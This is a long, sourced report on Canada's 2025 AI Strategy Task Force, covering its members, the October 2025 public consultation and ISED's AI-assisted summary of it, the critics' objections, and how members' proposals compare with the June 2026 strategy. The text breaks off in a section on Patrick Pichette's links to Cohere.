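# Canada's 2025 AI Strategy Task Force: its members, their advice and what the government did with it

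## Who was appointed, and on what terms

Evan Solomon, Canada's Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, appointed 28 advisers to the AI Strategy Task Force in the autumn of 2025 to help shape a new national AI strategy. They came from companies, universities, a union and a few non-profit bodies, and the government divided them among eight themes, such as infrastructure and security. They submitted separate memoranda rather than a joint report. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that ran the process, summarised the memoranda together with the answers to a public consultation held in October 2025. The strategy, *AI for All*, came out on 4 June 2026.

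### Earlier strategies and a failed law

Canada launched the world's first national AI strategy in 2017, mostly as a science programme. Murad Hemmadi (2025), in *Canada launches a new task force to update its AI strategy*, puts the original sum at $125 million (all amounts are in Canadian dollars). The money went to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and three AI institutes, Mila in Montreal, Vector in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton, to recruit and keep top researchers. For the 2022 update, the government had committed $443.8 million in April 2021, including $185 million to help turn research into products. The April 2024 budget promised $2 billion for computing capacity, $200 million to subsidise firms that adopt AI, and $50 million each for retraining displaced workers and for a new Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI).

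Legislation went less well. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of a larger bill called C-27, was Canada's first attempt at a comprehensive AI law. It died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended and unfinished bills lapsed, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). Critics had attacked the government for drafting it with almost no consultation, so the next government had an obvious reason to consult first.

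Prime Minister Mark Carney made Solomon the country's first AI minister in May 2025. By September, Solomon was saying that the government would not revive AIDA wholesale, though it did plan a new privacy law. He already had an Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, which had existed since 2019. The government had reshuffled it in March 2025, adding a group on AI safety under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the launch release, the task force had a "time-limited mandate" to contribute to one strategy, while the council would continue its work. Both co-chairs of the council, Diane Gutiw and Olivier Blais, also got seats on the task force.

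### The dates, promised and actual

Solomon announced the task force on 24 September 2025 at All In, an AI conference in Montreal. Global News' *Ottawa planning 'refreshed' AI strategy, minister says* (2025) put the planned membership at about 20. On 26 September, at the Empire Club in Toronto, Solomon named 26 members. The public consultation and the members' own consultations were to run from 1 to 31 October, which the government called a "national sprint". The members were to report in November, and the strategy was to follow before the end of the year.

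Solomon's remarks at the Montreal conference differ on how early that would have been. Global News quotes him as saying "almost two years ahead of schedule". BetaKit's *Minister Evan Solomon reveals Canada's AI Task Force* quotes him as saying that the strategy had originally been due at the end of 2026, which would make it one year early.

Either way, the government missed the new date. It moved the target to early 2026, published the member reports and its summary on 2 February, and previewed the strategy's structure in an economic update in April. Carney launched the strategy on 4 June (Government of Canada, *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, 2026), seven months after the one-month sprint ended. Its six pillars, slightly shortened from ISED's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, are protecting Canadians and their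 democracy, empowering Canadians, powering AI adoption, building the foundation for sovereign AI, scaling Canadian champions (companies the government singles out for support) and building trusted partnerships.

### What the members had to do

Each member was to consult their professional network, answer set questions on their assigned theme, and write a memorandum of five to seven pages within 30 days. Martin Patriquin reported these details in *Carney's haste may make bad AI policy* (2025), drawing on a seven-page government briefing he obtained for the business news site The Logic. A typical question was what would keep Canadian AI research "globally competitive and ethically grounded".

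Some members disliked the timetable from the start. "I'm not happy about it," said Ian Rae, who runs the cloud company Aptum and had earlier founded one of the first cloud platforms to keep its ownership and its servers in Canada. Rae was the only one to object by name. Others whom Patriquin interviewed were pleased to be included but expected such a mixed group to produce contradictory recommendations. One unnamed member feared that the plan was already written and the task force was just for show. Patriquin's newspaper column drew on only a handful of conversations, so we don't know how many of the 26 agreed. But the worry about contradictions followed from the task force's design, because members wrote separately and ISED had to reconcile their advice.

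Solomon defended the short timeline by saying that government suffers from "pilot-itis" and "committee-itis", and that a slow process would produce a policy already out of date. Joel Blit, an economist at the University of Waterloo, told The Canadian Press that a 30-day timeline for a national strategy was "almost unheard of" and that he liked the urgency, because Canada was slow to adopt new technology.

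The later delays weaken Solomon's case. Looking back in 2026 in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, University of Ottawa law professor Teresa Scassa called the timelines "simply unrealistic" because the member reports appeared only in February. She is inferring a bit much, since a February publication date doesn't show when the members handed in their work. Still, the government took five months longer than promised to do its own part, and it is hard to see what harm a few more weeks for the advisers would have done.

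### The 28 members

The table follows the final official list, ISED's *AI Strategy Taskforce*, with job titles shortened. The last column is used for the count further down and is not official.

| Theme | Member | Post at the time | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and talent | Gail Murphy | Professor and vice-president for research, University of British Columbia | University |
| | Diane Gutiw | Global AI research lead, CGI (IT consulting) | Business |
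| | Michael Bowling | Professor of computer science, University of Alberta | University |
| | Arvind Gupta | Professor of computer science, University of Toronto | University |
| Adoption across industry and governments | Olivier Blais | Co-founder, Moov.AI | Business |
| | Cari Covent | Data and AI adviser, technology executive | Business |
| | Dan Debow | Chair, Build Canada (policy advocacy) | Business |
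| Commercialization of AI | Louis Têtu | Executive chairman, Coveo (AI search) | Business |
| | Michael Serbinis | Chief executive, League | Business |
| | Adam Keating | Chief executive, CoLab | Business |
| Scaling champions and attracting investment | Patrick Pichette | General partner, Inovia Capital (venture capital) | Business |
| | Ajay Agrawal | Professor of strategic management, University of Toronto; founder, Creative Destruction Lab | University |
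| | Sonia Sennik | Chief executive, Creative Destruction Lab (start-up programme) | Business |
| | Ben Bergen | President, Council of Canadian Innovators (technology lobby group) | Business |
| Safe AI systems and public trust | Mary Wells | Dean of engineering, University of Waterloo | University |
| | Joelle Pineau | Chief AI officer, Cohere (AI developer) | Business |
| | Taylor Owen | Founding director, Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, McGill University | University |
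| | Doyin Adeyemi | Law and business student, University of Toronto | University |
| Education and skills | Natiea Vinson | Chief executive, First Nations Technology Council | Other |
| | Alex Laplante | Vice-president, Royal Bank of Canada | Business |
| | David Naylor | Professor of medicine and former president, University of Toronto | University |
| | Sarah Ryan | Senior research officer, Canadian Union of Public Employees | Other |
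| Infrastructure | Garth Gibson | Chief technology and AI officer, VDURA (data storage) | Business |
| | Ian Rae | Chief executive, Aptum (cloud computing) | Business |
| | Marc Etienne Ouimette | Chair, Digital Moment; affiliate researcher, Cambridge University | Business |
| Security | Shelly Bruce | Distinguished fellow, Centre for International Governance Innovation (think tank) | Other |
| | James Neufeld | Chief executive, samdesk (crisis alerts) | Business |
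| | Sam Ramadori | Co-president, LawZero (Bengio's AI safety organisation) | Other |

A few of these people have since changed jobs in ways that affect how to read their advice. Bergen was the first to move. BetaKit's *CCI president Benjamin Bergen leaves to lead CVCA* reported that he would take over the Canadian Venture Capital and Private Equity Association on 5 January 2026 and keep a board seat at the Council of Canadian Innovators. By the time his advice became public, he represented investors as well as start-ups.

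Pichette's case is more awkward. In September 2026 the government chose him to lead Digital Transformation Canada, a new agency that runs and buys technology for the federal government. At Inovia he had led the firm's investment in Cohere (Hemmadi, 2026), and he sat on Cohere's board from 2025 until that September, according to Catherine Morrison's *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job for $1* (2026). Members of Parliament questioned him about it on 19 November, and he told them he had left the board when he took the job. *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that he also promised to stay out of government business involving the company. The official list of the task force gives only his Inovia title, so a reader would see Pineau's link to Cohere but not his.

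Pichette and Agrawal also joined a more senior body, the 13-member National Council on Artificial Intelligence, which Carney set up on 2 October 2026 to advise on how the strategy should evolve. Nichols (2026), in *Federal government launches new national AI council*, identifies both as former members of the task force. The task force no longer exists, and ISED describes its mandate as complete.

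### From 26 to 28

*Government of Canada Launches AI Strategy Task Force and Public Engagement* (2025), the launch release as reprinted by the trade site Motion and Mechatronics, preserves the first list of members. Everyone on that list is also on the final one, which adds Sarah Ryan and Doyin Adeyemi.

Ryan, the union researcher, was the first member added. Patriquin counted 26 members on 6 October, while The Canadian Press counted 27 on 7 October and mentioned a public sector union among them. The government does not seem to have announced the addition or given a reason for it. Shortly before, Scassa had publicly pointed out that the task force had no one with expertise in labour, a gap that Ryan's appointment filled.

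Adeyemi's arrival is better documented, mostly by Gideon Christian, who studies AI and racial bias at the University of Calgary and was unhappy with it. Christian wrote in the magazine Policy Options that none of the 27 members at that point was Black. When Christian asked Solomon's office about this, it replied that it had "not received confirmation" that any member identified as Black. Christian then posted a composite of all 27 portraits on LinkedIn, which drew more than 100,000 impressions, and helped draft an open letter to Carney and Solomon. Sixty people signed the letter and sent it on 15 October, and the government afterwards added Adeyemi to the online list.

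Given the sequence of events, the protest very likely caused the appointment, although the government has not confirmed it. Christian called the appointment "a reactive gesture" and objected to the choice of a student without substantive expertise in AI when Canada has plenty of established Black experts in the field, but did not object to Adeyemi personally. Adeyemi also joined with at most 16 days left in the sprint, which ended on 31 October.

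The official list has 28 names under eight headings, and ISED's overview of the strategy also gives 28. Some pages give different totals. AI Governance Tracker's *Government of Canada launches 30-day AI Sprint and AI Strategy Task Force* gives 40 members and nine themes.

### Did industry dominate?

In an early post, *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy*, written when the list had 26 names, Teresa Scassa praised the members' talent and public spirit but found the group "clearly skewed towards rapid adoption and deployment of AI technologies". Few members specialised in ethics or social science. None was an expert on labour or the environment, and only three were assigned to consider safety and public trust. Scassa concluded that the government already had a strategy in mind and wanted advice to bolster it. She also told The Canadian Press that the membership was skewed towards "industry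 voices".

The table classifies members by their main occupation in September 2025, not by past jobs. "Business" covers people who work for companies, invest in them, or run organisations that speak for them or help them grow. "University" covers staff and students. On this basis, 16 members came from business, 8 from universities (one of them a student) and 4 from elsewhere, so business held 57% of the seats. It had held 16 of the 26 seats on the first list, or 62%, before two members from outside business were added.

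Several members could be classified differently. Ouimette's official titles are a charity chair and research affiliations, but Hemmadi (2025), in *Debow, Pichette and Pineau are among the tech leaders*, lists him as founder of the firm Cardinal Policy and a former policy executive at Amazon Web Services. Sennik's start-up programme grew out of a university, and Debow's Build Canada campaigns on policy and sells nothing. Without these three, the business count falls from 16 of 28 to 13, just under half. Agrawal is a professor who also co-founded an investment firm, and Hemmadi groups Vinson's First Nations Technology Council with the technology industry's organisations. Adding those two to the original 16 brings the business count to 18. Industry was the largest group under every classification, but whether it had a majority depends on how these members are classified.

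The split between business people and other members is more lopsided by theme than overall. Business people held 12 of the 13 seats on adoption, commercialization, scaling and infrastructure, and Agrawal held the other. They held 4 of the 15 seats on research, safety, education and security. Scassa's complaint fits the first group of themes very well and the second rather poorly, though the first covers most of what a government spends AI money on.

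Scassa also objected to the method. Telling members to consult their networks "sounds a lot like insider networking", she wrote, and conversations between private citizens would probably leave no records that anyone could request under the Access to Information Act. ISED later published the members' individual reports, and Scassa gave it credit for that, but the reports don't necessarily show who influenced each member's advice.

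A spokesperson for Solomon responded to The Canadian Press that the task force had "a diverse group of folks from across Canada as well as across sectors", which does not address the proportions. Solomon had tried to pre-empt the complaint on the day he named the members, calling the list balanced in "all sorts of ways" while conceding that "it ain't going to be perfect". One unnamed member told Patriquin that a $240 million federally funded deal, under which Cohere would buy computing from an American firm, was "a dumb, dumb deal". Patriquin took this as a sign that the government had not simply picked its friends, which gives Solomon's claim some support.

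Even the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), Ryan's employer, wrote to Solomon in November 2025 that the task force needed more civil society voices and more researchers on work, bias and privacy. Without them, CUPE (2025) argued, such consultations "lack legitimacy". Civil society groups made similar complaints in an open letter and boycotted the public consultation. A coalition from the cultural sector told a parliamentary committee on 6 October 2025 that it was disappointed to have no representative on the task force. The government later gave that sector its own body, the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and Culture, which it named on 19 November 2026, five months after the strategy came out (Canadian Heritage, *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council*, 2026).

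## The public consultation and how its answers were summarised

During the October sprint, anyone in Canada could answer the same questions the government had set for the task force, either through an online survey or by emailing a submission in any form. The following February, ISED published the results in *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), a 19-page "Summary of Inputs" also published in French as *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d'IA* (2026).

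### The questions

The survey had 26 open questions, three or four for each of the eight themes. One asked what supports would make Canadian AI companies "own the podium". Another asked how Canada could "build public trust in AI technologies while addressing the risks they present". ISED also printed prompts to steer the answers. The Canadian Bar Association's reply, *ISED Consultation on Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, reproduces the prompts for a question about Canada's research edge, which suggested topics such as "promising domains for breakthroughs and first-mover advantage".

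Most of the 26 questions were about how to get more AI, on the assumption that Canada wants it. None covered job losses, energy use or artists' copyright, though respondents wrote about all three. Some questions were also very hard for a layperson to answer. For example, few people could say how much "sovereign AI compute capacity" (computing power for AI under Canadian control and law) the country needs, "and in what formats".

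### Who answered

More than 11,300 people took part and gave about 64,600 answers, making this the largest public consultation in ISED's history. On average, each person answered fewer than six of the 26 questions, and each question received about 2,500 answers. ISED did not report how many answers each question actually received. So when the summary attributes a view on security to "respondents", readers can't tell whether 500 or 5,000 people wrote about security.

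Most participants (83%) wrote as individuals, and about 17% wrote for an organisation. Just over half of all participants called themselves interested Canadians, 19% were business representatives, and 13% were academics or researchers.

The figures on sectors are easy to misread. ISED's web page, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, mentions "more than 11,000 Canadians" and then lists sectors, starting with information technology at 35%. According to the full report, only 1,860 people named a sector, so the 35% is 645 people, or about 6% of everyone who took part. The counts for the 17 sectors add up to 2,773, so some people must have picked more than one. The survey also asked "What sector does your organization fall under?", which someone writing as a private individual had little reason to answer. These figures therefore can't show how much of the response came from the technology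 industry.

The data on age and location have similar gaps, as about 3,100 people gave each. Among those who gave a location, 39% were in Ontario and 7.6% in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population. The published shares add up to about 87%, and ISED doesn't explain the rest.

Even complete figures would not make the participants a representative sample of Canadians, because they chose to take part. Teresa Scassa argued that the one-month window made the selection worse. It "automatically skews the consultation towards big organizations with lots of resources", Scassa told Karadeglija (2025) in *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy*. The 83% share of individuals seems to conflict with that claim but doesn't refute it, since nobody knows who else would have written in with more time.

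### What people were worried about

Many of the participants' wishes matched the government's plans. They wanted Canada to keep its best researchers, build computing facilities under Canadian control and buy more from Canadian AI firms. Some proposed a sovereign wealth fund with a venture capital arm.

Many people also expressed "strong skepticism toward generative AI" (systems that produce content such as text and images) and demanded strict regulation with penalties for breaking it. Many warned of an AI bubble and preferred spending on education and social safety nets over pursuing global dominance. People feared losing their jobs to AI and wanted it to assist workers without replacing them. Artists and Indigenous communities objected to AI companies using creative work without permission or payment, and ISED reported calls for opt-in consent and fair compensation. Environmental concerns,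 including the energy and water that data centres use, appear in the summary under every theme except security, even though no consultation question mentioned them.

ISED gave no figures for any of these views and used only words such as "many" and "strongly emphasized". In April 2026 the technology news site BetaKit tried to supply figures in *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*. Its staff listed related words for four topics and used a short program to search the published answers for them. Words about economic growth appeared in 35.6% of entries, ethical harms in 34.6%, environmental harms in 27% and productivity in 21%.

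These percentages are at best a rough guide to what respondents thought, because a keyword search finds words without showing how people used them. BetaKit counted "ethical" as a sign of concern about harm, though someone might use it to praise ethical AI. The survey had also shown people words like "ethically grounded" and "investment" before they wrote anything. Adoption came second in the official summary because ISED followed the order of its eight themes, so its placement doesn't support BetaKit's suggestion that ISED had overplayed productivity.

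ISED wrote in its summary that stakeholders "were divided between optimism for AI's potential and skepticism about its risks". The technology blog Pixel Envy, in *Engagements on Canada's Next A.I. Strategy*, mocked the sentence for giving the impression that both sides carried similar weight, although by BetaKit's crude count they did.

Besides the survey answers, ISED received nearly 300 policy papers, letters and other submissions that did not follow the survey questions. Businesses asked for faster government purchasing and tax incentives. Non-profit groups wanted independent audits, strong copyright protection and a say for unions and Indigenous peoples. ISED summarised these submissions from businesses, government bodies and non-profits but skipped those from academics and private individuals, without giving a reason.

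### How ISED used AI to read the answers

Solomon confirmed in December 2025 that the government was using an internal AI platform to translate and summarise the comments. ISED later described the process in more detail, roughly as follows.

The answers first went through SimpleSurvey, a Canadian survey tool that picks out keywords, topics and positive or negative sentiment. ISED then ran them through a "classification pipeline" built on four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned up the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff checked the results at several stages. Outside researchers commented on the method and suggested using the member reports to help find minority opinions worth keeping. ISED processed the member reports in the same way.

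Finally, ISED used the models' output to draft the Summary of Inputs, parts of which were "paraphrased or taken directly" from that output. The English edition prints the paragraph disclosing this twice in a row, in almost the same words, which suggests the final text was not proofread very carefully. ISED has not said which passages came from a model.

ISED gave only one measure of accuracy, "at least a 90% success rate in categorizing responses into specific intents". An intent here seems to mean a particular point a respondent made. The figure most likely means that staff checked a batch of sorted answers and agreed with the models at least nine times in ten. It could also mean that the models assigned nine in ten answers to a category, whether or not it was the right one. ISED did not publish how many answers were in the batch, how it picked them or who judged them.

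Under the first interpretation, the models could have misclassified up to about 6,500 answers, and an average does not show which answers those were. Scassa had warned in December that AI might handle polished industry submissions differently from "more passionate" ones by people afraid for their jobs. If the models had misclassified 6,000 informal answers and no others, the success rate would still be just over 90%.

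The rate also covers only the sorting of answers into themes. It doesn't measure whether the themes were well chosen, or whether the summary written from the sorted answers gave each view its proper weight.

### Did the summary hide disagreement?

For *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, uploaded all 32 reports from task force members to the AI services ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the major themes and areas of disagreement. He compared the results with ISED's summary and concluded that the government had softened blunt advice into "government-speak".

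According to Geist, the members consistently argued that Canada is good at research but bad at turning it into businesses, while ISED presented every theme as an equal priority. Some members said slow government purchasing and funding decisions were holding the country back. Some thought grants shielded firms from competition and government contracts would do more good. Some wanted to regulate quickly, while others feared broad rules would hurt Canadian firms. Geist found little of this in the official summary, and considered the disagreement over regulation the most important omission.

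Geist's method is weak evidence by itself, because two AI summaries of the same documents will differ anyway and he had asked specifically for disagreements. He also overstates the case on procurement. ISED's summary discusses procurement several times, but it leaves out the argument that contracts should replace grants.

But Geist's conclusion is more reliable than the test he based it on, because people who read the reports themselves came to a similar view. A BetaKit reporter went through all 348 pages, and *We read every submission from Canada's AI task force* called the result "fractured but urgent". Jaxson Khan, a former ISED policy adviser, read some of the reports and wrote that the "diagnosis is often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not" (quoted in BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*). ISED, however, described "general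 consensus among participants" on what public trust depends on.

Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, was more troubled by the method. In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost pointed out that ISED had not disclosed its prompts, sorting criteria or procedures for human review, or explained why it needed four models. Three of the four came from American companies, although ISED had praised the process as "Canadian-centred". Respondents could not opt out of having the models process their answers, and ISED did not say whether any data had left the country. Attard-Frost also found that the summary included recommendations for both robust regulation and streamlined rules without showing how many people wanted either, and called the result a "false consensus".

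Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who took part in an earlier federal consultation, was less concerned, telling BetaKit that such reports are meant to give "a flavour of what the discussion was". That is a fair defence of a short summary, but it doesn't explain why ISED withheld the prompts. When BetaKit asked how the government had weighted the answers, the minister's office referred it to the published documents without answering the question.

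The body of the summary reports respondents' calls for "meaningful regulation" and penalties, but Scassa objected that the conclusion favours certification standards, audits and AI literacy, which amount to self-regulation without a legal framework. Scassa called this "a rather convenient consensus" because it matched what the government was probably planning anyway. The conclusion goes a little further than that, since it also lists strict liability laws among the security measures, but it omits the penalties and doesn't mention generative AI.

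ISED deserves credit for publishing the material that people needed to criticise it. Geist mistakenly wrote that the government had posted the member reports but not the public's answers. ISED (2026) dates its dataset of those answers 2 February, and The Wire Report's *Canadians concerned about AI's impact on environment, children* (2026) puts the release of the results on 3 February. Scassa praised the department for releasing the reports and the answers without requiring an access to information request, and argued that this should become standard practice. Publishing the answers does carry a privacy risk, because although ISED removed names, Attard-Frost found that the file still contains job descriptions, employers and personal stories that could identify people.

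Anyone can use the dataset to check the summary. A reader could sort 200 randomly chosen answers to one question by hand and estimate, to within about seven percentage points, how common a view was among the people who answered it. But without the prompts, nobody outside the government can rerun ISED's own analysis.

### The boycott and the People's Consultation

Some of the government's best-informed critics refused to take part in the consultation, so they are missing from the dataset. On 24 October 2025, McKelvey asked fellow academics to sign a protest letter (*Public opposition to 30 AI Sprint / People's Consultation on AI*, 2025). Civil liberties and digital rights groups that had been active on AIDA led the effort.

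Forty-one organisations and more than 120 individuals signed the letter, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*. The signatories included Amnesty International's Canadian sections, the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association, PEN Canada and Ronald Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab, a digital rights research group at the University of Toronto. A local of CUPE also signed, even though a CUPE researcher sat on the task force. The organisers date the letter to October, but a copy posted by Canadian Quakers is dated 6 November, so it seems to have circulated in more than one version.

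The signatories demanded that the government extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, make the task force more representative and rewrite the survey, which they considered biased towards business. They listed ten kinds of harm from AI, including algorithmic wage discrimination and sexual deepfakes, and argued that nobody could respond properly to such large questions in 30 days. They called the process a "pseudo-consultation" and declined to participate.

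The government did not extend the deadline. ISED released its results the day after the deadline the signatories had requested. If it had agreed to the extension and taken the same three months to go through the answers, it would have finished in early May, about a month before the strategy came out. That would have been tight, but the request was more reasonable than it must have looked in October.

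By boycotting the consultation, the signatories also lost the chance to put detailed evidence about harms into the official record, although forty-one more submissions would hardly have changed the totals.

Instead, the groups ran their own People's Consultation on AI, which they launched on 21 January 2026. It offered a basic form, an advanced one for people with expertise, and a guide for holding small local discussions, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada's 30-day rapid sprint* (2026). The organisers extended the deadline from 15 March to 23 March. On 30 March they sent the submissions to Carney, Solomon and Industry Minister Mélanie Joly, and posted them online. By then the open letter had 275 signatories, according to the covering email by Cynthia Khoo (2026) of the Citizen Lab.

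The People's Consultation on AI received 65 submissions, twelve of them from local discussions. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that several dealt with job losses. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted mandatory equity and human rights assessments for AI in the public sector. Participants in a discussion run by the AI Ethical Futures Lab suggested taxing corporations that benefit from AI. A Vancouver parents' group objected to public debate that treats AI as inevitable. Several submissions cited the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had deactivated the shooter's ChatGPT account but had not told the police.

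The People's Consultation received 65 submissions, while the official consultation had 11,300 participants, and neither can be taken to represent the public. The People's Consultation does have the advantage of being short enough for one person to read in full. Ministers received it two months after ISED finished summarising the official consultation and two months before the strategy appeared. Khoo asked them to consider it for future laws as well.

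ISED allowed more time when it consulted the public on AI transparency later that year. That survey, announced in *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), ran from 23 July to 23 September and came with a discussion paper on the five issues it covered.

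## Advice on industry, computing, research and skills, and what became of it

Twenty-one of the 28 task force members worked on themes other than safety and security. Most wanted the government to spend money or change a programme, so their advice is fairly easy to compare with what the government later promised.

### Judging what the government took up

ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the full text of *AI for All*, lists "key actions" under most of its headings. In the table, "adopted" means one of these actions does roughly what the member asked. "In part" means the action is smaller, vaguer or only a promise to study the matter, and "absent" means no action matches the proposal.

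| Member | Chief proposal | Closest action in the June 2026 strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy | More basic research funding and new AI research hubs, including one in British Columbia | More money for existing institutes, no new hubs | In part |
| Gutiw | A funded national AI literacy strategy | National AI Literacy Initiative | Adopted |
| Bowling | More AI research chairs | From 130 chairs to nearly 200 | Adopted |
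| Gupta | A new, multidisciplinary chairs programme | Expansion of the existing programme | In part |
| Blais | A fund to modernise public and private data systems | $200 million for health data only | In part |
| Covent | "AI Mission Canada" programmes in key sectors | AI Missions Program, starting with health | Adopted |
| Debow | Lower capital gains tax for founders, staff and investors | A study of ways to encourage reinvestment | In part |
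| Têtu | A shared set of AI tools that no foreign power can switch off | Computing and cloud services under Canadian control | In part |
| Serbinis | Three investment funds worth $9 billion | One fund of $500 million | In part |
| Keating | Research subsidies that depend on commercial success | A review of innovation programmes | In part |
| Pichette | Cohere as national champion, with very large contracts | Support for Canadian models, no contracts | In part |
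| Agrawal | Five "moonshots" with measurable goals | One health mission, no numerical goal yet | In part |
| Sennik | Government purchases in place of grants | More purchases, but more subsidies too | In part |
| Bergen | Computing that is "as Canadian as possible" | Canadian control, with room for foreign partners | In part |
| Vinson | $5.2 billion for First Nations connectivity | General promise of fibre and satellite links | Absent |
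| Laplante | A national framework for AI in schools | Training and learning kits for teachers | In part |
| Naylor | No new agencies; a temporary group to write one integrated plan | None | Absent |
| Ryan | Lifelong learning, with incentives for employers to train staff | An assessment of mid-career training | In part |
| Gibson | National computing facilities, starting with three small data centres | A public supercomputer and much larger data centres | Adopted |
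| Rae | A law giving Canadian entities authority over critical foreign-run cloud services | None | Absent |
| Ouimette | A large computing cluster with federal backing | Partnerships for large data centres | In part |

The proposals come from summaries by BetaKit, whose reporter picked about three ideas per member, and by Hemmadi (2026), in *Ottawa advised to choose champions and spend big to build AI industry*. Choosing different ideas would change some results. For example, the government provided more research chairs, as Bowling wanted, but not the extra funding Bowling sought for non-profit research organisations. ISED posted all 32 memoranda as a ZIP file, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

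By this count, the government adopted four of the 21 proposals, adopted 14 in part and left out three. The 14 include proposals from Debow, Keating and Ryan that got only a study, a review and an assessment, and a stricter reader would count those as left out.

Even when the strategy fully matches a member's advice, that doesn't show the member persuaded anyone. Gibson wanted national computing facilities and the strategy includes a public supercomputer, but the government began taking applications to build it on 15 April, seven weeks before the strategy came out, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026). Part of the money came from the 2024 budget, which predates the task force.

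The Logic traced the strategy's $1.75 billion for venture capital to the 2025 budget, so this money isn't new either. The law firm Miller Thomson breaks it down into $1 billion for a fund that invests in other venture funds and $750 million for companies at an early stage of growth.

Outside the task force, the national AI institutes lobbied for a $434 million renewal of the strategy, Hemmadi reported, and some respondents to the public consultation wanted a sovereign wealth fund.

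A new measure that closely resembles an unusual proposal would be better evidence of influence. The closest case is Covent's suggestion of "AI Mission Canada", for which Covent gave the example of hospital triage tools that cut waiting times. The government then created an AI Missions Program whose first mission is in health, with shorter emergency room waits among its aims. But Agrawal had proposed something similar, and governments often organise innovation policy around "missions", so even this match is only suggestive.

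### Funds, tax cuts or contracts

The members largely agreed that Canada struggles to turn its research into companies, but not on the remedy.

Serbinis asked for $9 billion in new funds. A $2 billion fund would invest in venture capital funds that back very young companies, and another $2 billion would go to companies raising their first larger rounds. A $5 billion sovereign wealth fund would invest $50 million to $500 million at a time in companies already growing. Serbinis expected this to at least triple the number of start-ups that get financing.

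The government chose a $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund, one-eighteenth of the amount Serbinis requested. At the deal sizes he had in mind for the wealth fund, it would pay for between one and ten investments. The government said it might also use its recently announced sovereign wealth fund "where appropriate". The whole strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending, about a quarter of his request, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (2026).

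The new fund can buy shares in companies directly. As The Logic noted, that is a change for the federal government, which has usually given start-ups grants or loan-like financing, or put money into venture funds. Keating, by contrast, had recommended that two federal lenders, the Business Development Bank of Canada and Export Development Canada, stop backing start-ups directly and invest only through the best private funds.

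Pichette wanted the government to require Canada's eight largest pension funds to put 1% of their assets into a new venture fund for the next five years, and eventually to commit 5% to national technology priorities. Pension managers would have to take venture capital risk whether or not they thought it was good for pensioners. The plan would also bring a lot of money into the business Pichette worked in. The strategy contains no such requirement.

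Several founders and investors wanted lower taxes on capital gains, the profit from selling assets such as shares. Keating proposed abolishing the tax for founders and staff of small companies. Debow proposed exempting up to $25 million per business and letting people postpone the tax if they reinvested in private Canadian firms. Serbinis wanted a Canadian version of the American "qualified small business stock" rule, which lets founders and early investors sell shares in some small companies with little or no federal tax. Debow wrote, "Canadian talent is leaving because their economic upside is greater elsewhere." That may be true, but founders and investors would themselves pay less tax under these proposals.

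In June the government promised only that the Department of Finance would explore ways to encourage reinvestment in time for the 2026 budget. Bergen, by then head of the venture capital association, told BetaKit that the strategy's measures could "crowd in domestic private investment" if "done right".

The budget of 5 November 2026 introduced a tax break, the Canada Growth Incentive. *Canada to implement QSBS-style tax incentive and ‘level playing field’ with US* (Soltys, 2026) likens it to the American rule that Serbinis had named. *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget* (McIntyre, 2026) presents it as a response to entrepreneurs who wanted to match the American programme. Serbinis therefore got one of his main requests five months after the strategy, though much of the technology industry had asked for the same thing.

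Members also wanted changes to the Scientific Research and Experimental Development (SR&ED) tax incentive, which refunds part of what companies spend on research. Ouimette pointed out that a firm can claim the chips it buys to train a model but not the cost of adapting that model to a particular industry, which is the work most businesses need. In June the government promised only to "leverage" the existing credit. It did change SR&ED in the November budget, and *What tech leaders need to know from Budget 2026* (Kervin, 2026) counts those changes among the most important for technology companies.

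Sennik argued for "procurement over grants", with the government acting as the first customer for promising companies. A contract gives a young firm revenue and a reference to show other buyers, and gives the government something it can use. Ramadori, who wrote on security, also thought Canada did not need "yet another tax incentive or funding program". He had found it hard to sell to Canadian customers when he led the start-up BrainBox AI.

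The government promised to become a "strategic anchor customer" for Canadian firms, but set no target for how much it would buy. It also put another $500 million into a regional programme that supports AI adoption and commercialization, so it accepted Sennik's advice to buy from Canadian firms but not the advice to shift away from subsidies. Serbinis more specifically proposed requiring federal agencies to set aside part of their research budgets for small businesses, as American agencies do. The strategy includes neither that requirement nor the Liberals' 2025 election promise to refund 20% of what small and medium-sized businesses spend on adopting AI.

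According to *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026), the November budget added $1 billion for AI in the public service. Whether Sennik's advice has much effect will depend on how much of that money goes to Canadian suppliers.

### Cohere and its investor on the task force

Pichette proposed that the government declare Cohere its "national LLM champion" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots). He wanted Cohere to receive contracts worth over $1 billion each for work in the public service and defence. His own firm, Inovia, was a major investor in Cohere.

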